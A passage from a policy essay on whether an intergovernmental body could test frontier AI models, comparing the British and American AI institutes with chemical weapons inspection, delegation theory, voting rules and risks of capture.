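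A treaty could give testers a legal right that the institutes lack, but a country might weaken that right when writing it into its own law. In 1998 the US Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, nobody may wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection, but the president may deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection could threaten national security. The treaty itself is stricter about short-notice challenge inspections. According to *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a profile by the American nonprofit NTI, blocking one takes a three-quarters vote of the organisation's Executive Council.

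If Congress had written a law like this for AI testers, Google could not legally have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the testers saw it. But the law would not have prevented the suspensions of British access in 2026, because the US government could still have refused access.

Secrecy is harder to maintain when members are rivals. Russia tried to hack the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 2018 despite being a member, according to *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, wrote the memo to help the United States win votes. An AI tester with access to unreleased models would be an even more attractive target. However, Chinese membership might make it possible to test Chinese models before release, which no Western institute is publicly known to have done.

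Having many funders protects a body only if they have to pay. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes UN agencies fighting over mandates as voluntary donations shrink. They lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at other agencies' expense. Even the first contribution could be hard to find. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that governments at a 2024 UN summit had no appetite for an ambitious new AI institution "and even less money".

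Staff nationality may be the easiest difference to manage. The American export order of June 2026 treated all foreigners alike. Under the chemical weapons law, by contrast, if the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a search warrant that names each international inspector and lists the areas, documents and computers they may examine. A host state could similarly approve AI testers one by one, which would let it exclude a suspected spy without excluding everyone of the same nationality. It could also abuse the procedure to keep out the best testers.

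### What many masters do to an agency

Political scientists use the theory of delegation to study the effect of having several governments in charge. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a "principal" to an "agent" that acts on its behalf. The principal must be able to take the authority back. An agent can let its principal down by making too little effort or by steering policy toward its own preferences. Principals guard against this by choosing agents carefully, monitoring them and punishing them when necessary.

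Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway a principal deliberately gives an agent, from autonomy, the agent's room for independent action once controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had plenty of discretion, because they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results. The US AI institute has been in a similar position since June 2026, free to test models but not to publish reports on them.

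An agency that answers to one government is in trouble as soon as that government changes its mind. If it answers to several, the outcome depends on how they vote. Suppose 20 governments run a testing body, and each independently has a 10% chance of being hostile to it in any given year.

| Decision | Votes needed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One government closes its own institute | Its own | 10% |
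| Members close the shared body | 11 of 20 hostile | Less than one in a million |
| Members approve a report by two-thirds | 14 of 20 willing | 99.8% |
| Members approve a report unanimously | All 20 willing | 12% |

A body with 20 member governments is almost impossible to close, but it can publish very little if all of them must agree. Requiring a two-thirds majority for publication avoids most of this deadlock.

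These numbers make the shared body look better than it would be, because governments don't decide independently. Allies vote together, and a large contributor can put pressure on small ones. The rule for counting abstentions also matters. FDD explains that abstentions don't count in the OPCW's full conference, so the 2002 motion to dismiss its director-general passed with 87% of the counted votes, despite 43 abstentions. If it had needed two-thirds of the members present, it would have failed with 49%.

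In the OPCW's Executive Council, by contrast, a decision on substance needs two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so 14 abstentions can block it even if nobody votes against. This is a serious obstacle, because many governments prefer not to take sides between great powers. FDD counted 38 frequent abstainers among the organisation's 193 members, along with 27 states that regularly voted with Russia.

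Russia's efforts to protect Syria show how much difference a voting rule can make. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the Security Council to block the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It had no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted the next year to set up their own investigating team. Russia's veto delayed the work by a few years but did not stop it. In April 2020 the new team attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force.

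Majority voting has a less obvious weakness, which is that a group may have no settled preference at all. *Politics of Collective Principals* cites earlier research on this problem, including the worry that some members will manipulate the procedure. Suppose that three governments have to decide what to do with a test report that embarrasses a developer:

| Government | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
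|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full report | Summary | Nothing |
| B | Summary | Nothing | Full report |
| C | Nothing | Full report | Summary |

All three positions are reasonable. A wants openness, and B fears that the details would help attackers. C, the developer's home state, would like no publication at all but prefers a full report to a summary that leaves out the developer's defence. Two of the three prefer the full report to a summary, two prefer a summary to nothing, and two prefer nothing to the full report. Whatever they choose, a majority would prefer another option. If they vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the chair can determine the result by choosing the order. A rule written in advance, such as automatic publication of a summary after 30 days, would make the vote unnecessary.

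Hawkins and colleagues also predict that governments will delegate less in the first place when they want different things or when the voting rules don't match the distribution of power. Both conditions make delegation to an AI body less likely today. Under the OPCW's rule of one vote per member, the United States would have the same formal weight as a country with no frontier developers. Weighted voting would make membership more attractive to the United States but would put off almost every other government.

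This prediction is about whether governments will create a body, not whether it would work. If the United States and China ever agreed to an international tester, it would be because they had come to want some of the same things, so their behaviour in 2026 would be a poor guide to how they would treat it. Their present quarrels are therefore better evidence that governments won't create such a body soon than that it would fail if they did.

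Hawkins and colleagues find that governments control international agents in much the same way as domestic ones, and that effective control is "not inherently more difficult" to design at the international level. That supports learning from national institutes. But their theory of delegation is mainly about the relationship between an agency and the governments that gave it authority. Developers are outside that relationship because they can't change an institute's mandate, but they can still stop its work by withholding their models. In September 2026 the White House was in the same position toward the UK institute. Delegation theory is therefore more useful for designing an international body's board than for predicting whether the body will get access to models.

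### Two institutes are close to one case

Only the British and American institutes are known to have had regular access to unreleased frontier models. Two cases are a small sample, and these institutes are not independent of each other. Their governments announced them in the same month, they examine the same companies' models, and both have recruited or tried to recruit from those companies. They have also shared methods and compared results since 2024. If the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had been less willing to let officials in, both institutes would probably have failed.

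The evidence about these two institutes is also incomplete, since neither lists all its tests, and developers decide which fixes to announce. Suppose a good institute finds something useful in eight of every ten tests and a poor one in four. If each publishes only its three best results, readers see three successes from each and cannot tell which institute is better.

The published record on the institutes could be too flattering or too harsh, and outsiders can't tell which, so they can't correct it simply by marking it down. Institutes may hide their failures, but they also keep some successes quiet, such as classified findings and flaws that a company repaired without an announcement, and journalists are quick to report refusals of access.

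The sample is also skewed toward willing governments, because a country that dislikes the idea of an AI safety institute doesn't set one up. An intergovernmental body would probably include some reluctant members that joined to monitor the others or to avoid being left out.

Finally, some of the evidence comes from a calmer period. The joint tests of 2024 took place before any government treated a new model's hacking skills as a national asset. The institutes' survival is also weak evidence, since most new public bodies last at least three years. Events since April 2026 are probably a better guide to the conditions an international body would face, but they provide only a few months of evidence.

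### One fact, opposite conclusions

Supporters and opponents of an international body both cite the American suspension of British access. Supporters point out that Britain had no legal right to access the models and conclude that testers need one. Opponents reply that a government willing to shut out its closest ally for its own convenience would also ignore a legal right.

The suspension can't settle this, because both sides would have expected it. Britain was relying on goodwill, which can end whether or not the United States would honour a formal promise. To decide between the two views, we need cases where a host state had already accepted a foreign inspector's right and then found it inconvenient.

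The chemical weapons law could supply some evidence, because it requires the president to report yearly to the relevant congressional committees on inspections, including how many took place on American soil. If presidents have rarely used their power to refuse inspections, despite decades of opportunities, that would support the view that host states generally keep such promises, while frequent refusals would support the opponents. Few or no refusals would still leave some doubt, because presidents have never faced a challenge inspection, the most intrusive kind.

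A small experiment with AI would be more direct. The United States could give a few named British testers a binding right to examine certain models before release. The first months would prove little, because the United States would give up almost nothing by honouring the right. But if the testers kept their access when a new model alarmed American officials, as Mythos Preview did, that would be strong evidence that a legal right makes a difference.

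An EU order to open a model that the US government had told the developer not to share would also help, as would knowing how China treats foreign testers who ask for unreleased Chinese models. If every government with a leading developer refuses, the obstacle is probably the value of the models. If only the United States refuses, the more likely explanation is its current politics, which an election can change.

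### How much should the record change anyone's mind?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether national experience is relevant. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that delegation would work, meaning that an intergovernmental body would get regular access to frontier models and test them well. They then learn that national institutes have done this. Suppose the probability of learning this is 80% if delegation would work and 40% if it wouldn't.

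The institutes' success raises the belief from 30% to about 46%. By Bayes' rule, the new figure is (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 0.24 ÷ 0.52.

That assumes national experience is relevant to an international body. Suppose instead that there is only a 0.3 chance that it is relevant, and that if it isn't, the observation has a probability of 0.5 whether or not delegation would work. The probability of the observation if delegation would work is then (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.59. If delegation wouldn't work, it is (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.47. Because these probabilities are close, the belief rises only to 35%.

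| Chance that national experience is relevant | Belief that delegation would work, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 | 46% |

Evidence against delegation needs the same discount. Suppose that an interruption of access has a probability of 0.4 if delegation would work and 0.8 if it wouldn't. If national experience is certainly relevant, an interruption lowers the probability that delegation would work from 30% to 18%. If national experience has only a 0.3 chance of being relevant, the probability falls only to 25%. An opponent who dismisses the institutes' successes because they are national can't treat the troubles of 2026 as decisive.

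Counting the same evidence twice causes the opposite error. The British and American institutes succeeded for much the same reasons, so the second success adds little to the first. Someone who treated the two successes as independent and fully relevant would raise their estimate from 30% to 63%. Even if both are fully relevant, 46% is closer to the right answer.

The real chance of relevance is anyone's guess, and it isn't the same for everything a body might do.

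### From measurement to enforcement

In 2023, Ho and colleagues separated the functions that an international body might perform. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews later proposals and finds that many researchers think it would be inappropriate to copy any one existing institution, and that several prefer to combine functions from different ones. The record of the national institutes should also be divided by function.

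| Function | Closest experience so far | How strongly the institutes' record bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tests of unreleased models by two institutes, joint tests of public models by many | Fairly strongly |
| Standards | Shared software and a voluntary guide | Moderately |
| Assessment | Two international panels | Moderately, but the panels are better evidence |
| Inspection | Nuclear and chemical inspectors | Weakly |
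| Enforcement | The EU AI Office | Hardly at all |

Measurement carries over best because skills such as breaking a model's safeguards don't depend on who employs the tester. The OPCW's experience suggests that an intergovernmental body can also establish technical findings and share them with its members even when a member is the suspect. After the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny fell ill in 2020, the organisation identified a nerve agent from the Novichok family, and FDD reports that German, French and Swedish laboratories supported the finding. Russia denied involvement but could not keep other members from learning the result. The full report, however, went only to member states.

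On standards, the institutes have shown that several governments can share software and agree on a voluntary guide, but not that rivals can agree on a binding rule. Members of the OPCW, including Russia, did agree on one in 2019, when they added some Novichok agents to the list of chemicals that states must declare. But the agent used against Navalny the following year was a related one not on the list. An AI standard that named particular models or techniques would have the same weakness, so a rule based on what a model can do would probably last longer.

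ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both argued for shared standards at the Security Council in September, and that Altman also asked for fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing the reports. American policy has moved a little in this direction. According to The Straits Times, a new White House task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If other countries required similar reports, an international body could start by creating a common reporting form, which would not require access to models.

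Scientific assessment can be studied in international bodies directly, without analogies to national institutes. The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covers seven subjects, from the economy to child safety. By comparison, the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, takes six or seven years to complete each cycle, partly because governments review its drafts and approve the summaries.

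Faster reporting leaves less time for review. Oweke points out that the IPCC's long cycle allows extensive review, and that the AI panel can also issue short briefs with less scrutiny than its yearly reports. The institutes still matter as one source of the research that the panel reviews.

Inspection is much further from what the institutes do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes inspectors who would search for undeclared clusters of AI chips, check data centre designs for hidden rooms, and use cameras to detect tampering. This work is closer to nuclear inspection than to model testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many such methods need substantial access to data centres. It suggests building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring intrudes less on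 other activities.

The UK institute could contribute research on verification. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list verification among several underdeveloped subjects and suggest that the institute take on one or more of them with ARIA, the British agency for ambitious research. They argue that the institute is well placed to act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That is a reason to expect good research from it, but the proposal is a hopeful one and does not provide a record of inspections.

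The institutes have no enforcement powers, so their record offers no evidence about enforcement. The EU AI Office does have such powers, but it relies on a shared market and a court that most of the world lacks. An AI body could have a more modest role, establishing the facts and leaving penalties to governments, as happened with the OPCW after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The OPCW issued technical reports, but its members never voted on a condemnation or an inspection of Russian sites. Britain instead organised sanctions and expulsions with its allies.

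*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also separates these jobs. It proposes four institutions: national regulation of developers, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and an American-led partnership with allies. It predicts that governments will approach them in small steps. Under that plan, weak evidence about enforcement would not justify delaying a body that only measures.

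### Concentrated power and capture

Critics of international oversight mainly fear that it will produce either an unaccountable bureaucracy that no voter can remove or a tool of whichever government or company is strongest. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same two complaints about the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They conclude that states control some international bodies better than others, as is also true of domestic agencies.

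The first fear has some support. In *International organizations as collective agents*, Graham studied the World Health Organization's efforts to improve health systems between 1982 and 2008 and found that internal divisions made the organisation harder for states to control. Oversight, the choice of staff and the threat of sanctions all work less well when an organisation contains several bureaucracies. An AI testing body might face the same problem if it spread dangerous tests across several laboratories to limit the damage from one team's mistake. If the laboratories belonged to national institutes, each would at least answer to its own government.

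A body with access to every frontier model could also become dangerously powerful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that concentrated access to AI could give a few organisations disproportionate economic or political authority, while wide access raises the question of whether anyone can monitor powerful systems. It argues that neither is automatically safe and that the result depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

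The danger with an international tester depends largely on what it is allowed to do. A body that measures models and publishes the results has some influence, but it can't decide who uses them. One that licenses models can make or ruin a company. Even a body without legal powers would hold something very valuable if it stored unreleased models with their safeguards removed. Drafters could reduce the danger by leaving the models on the developers' computers and letting a separate court or panel hear appeals. But the developer could then watch the tests, and appeals would slow urgent decisions.

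Developers may already be shaping the rules. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagreed about the US government's role. Their agreement makes a law easier to pass, but it should also make other countries cautious, because the companies that need testing favour a body led by their own government.

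The UN panel shows how influence can be less visible. Governments widely agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 experts work mainly for American ones, Oweke reports. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI hardly mentions the people who develop and train the systems, which could hide their responsibility from the governments that rely on the report. Salvaggio attributes this to an attempt to be neutral.

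With one expert in ten, industry is far from controlling the panel, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build these systems. The definition isn't evidence that companies wrote the report either, since Salvaggio traces it to earlier texts from the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Oweke's other criticism is harder to answer. Governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, so they founded the panel on a vague resolution that didn't say how its rules of procedure would be set. The IPCC's member states set such rules themselves, including those on conflicts of interest. An AI testing body would need clear rules on shareholdings and on jobs with developers before it hired anyone.

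National institutes are also at risk of capture, because they recruit from the same companies and need the companies' cooperation even more than a body with treaty rights would. Capture is therefore a reason for careful rules in both cases, and a weak argument for preferring national bodies.

Critics also have to compare an international body with what would happen without one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from failures of governance at 14–17% if current practice continues. It also warns that competition tempts developers to press for weaker rules. The estimates are judgements about the danger and don't show that an international body would reduce it. But without such a body, the power that worries critics stays with a few companies and the governments that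 can give them orders. A voter in Kenya or Brazil has even less influence over a private company in San Francisco than over an international board.
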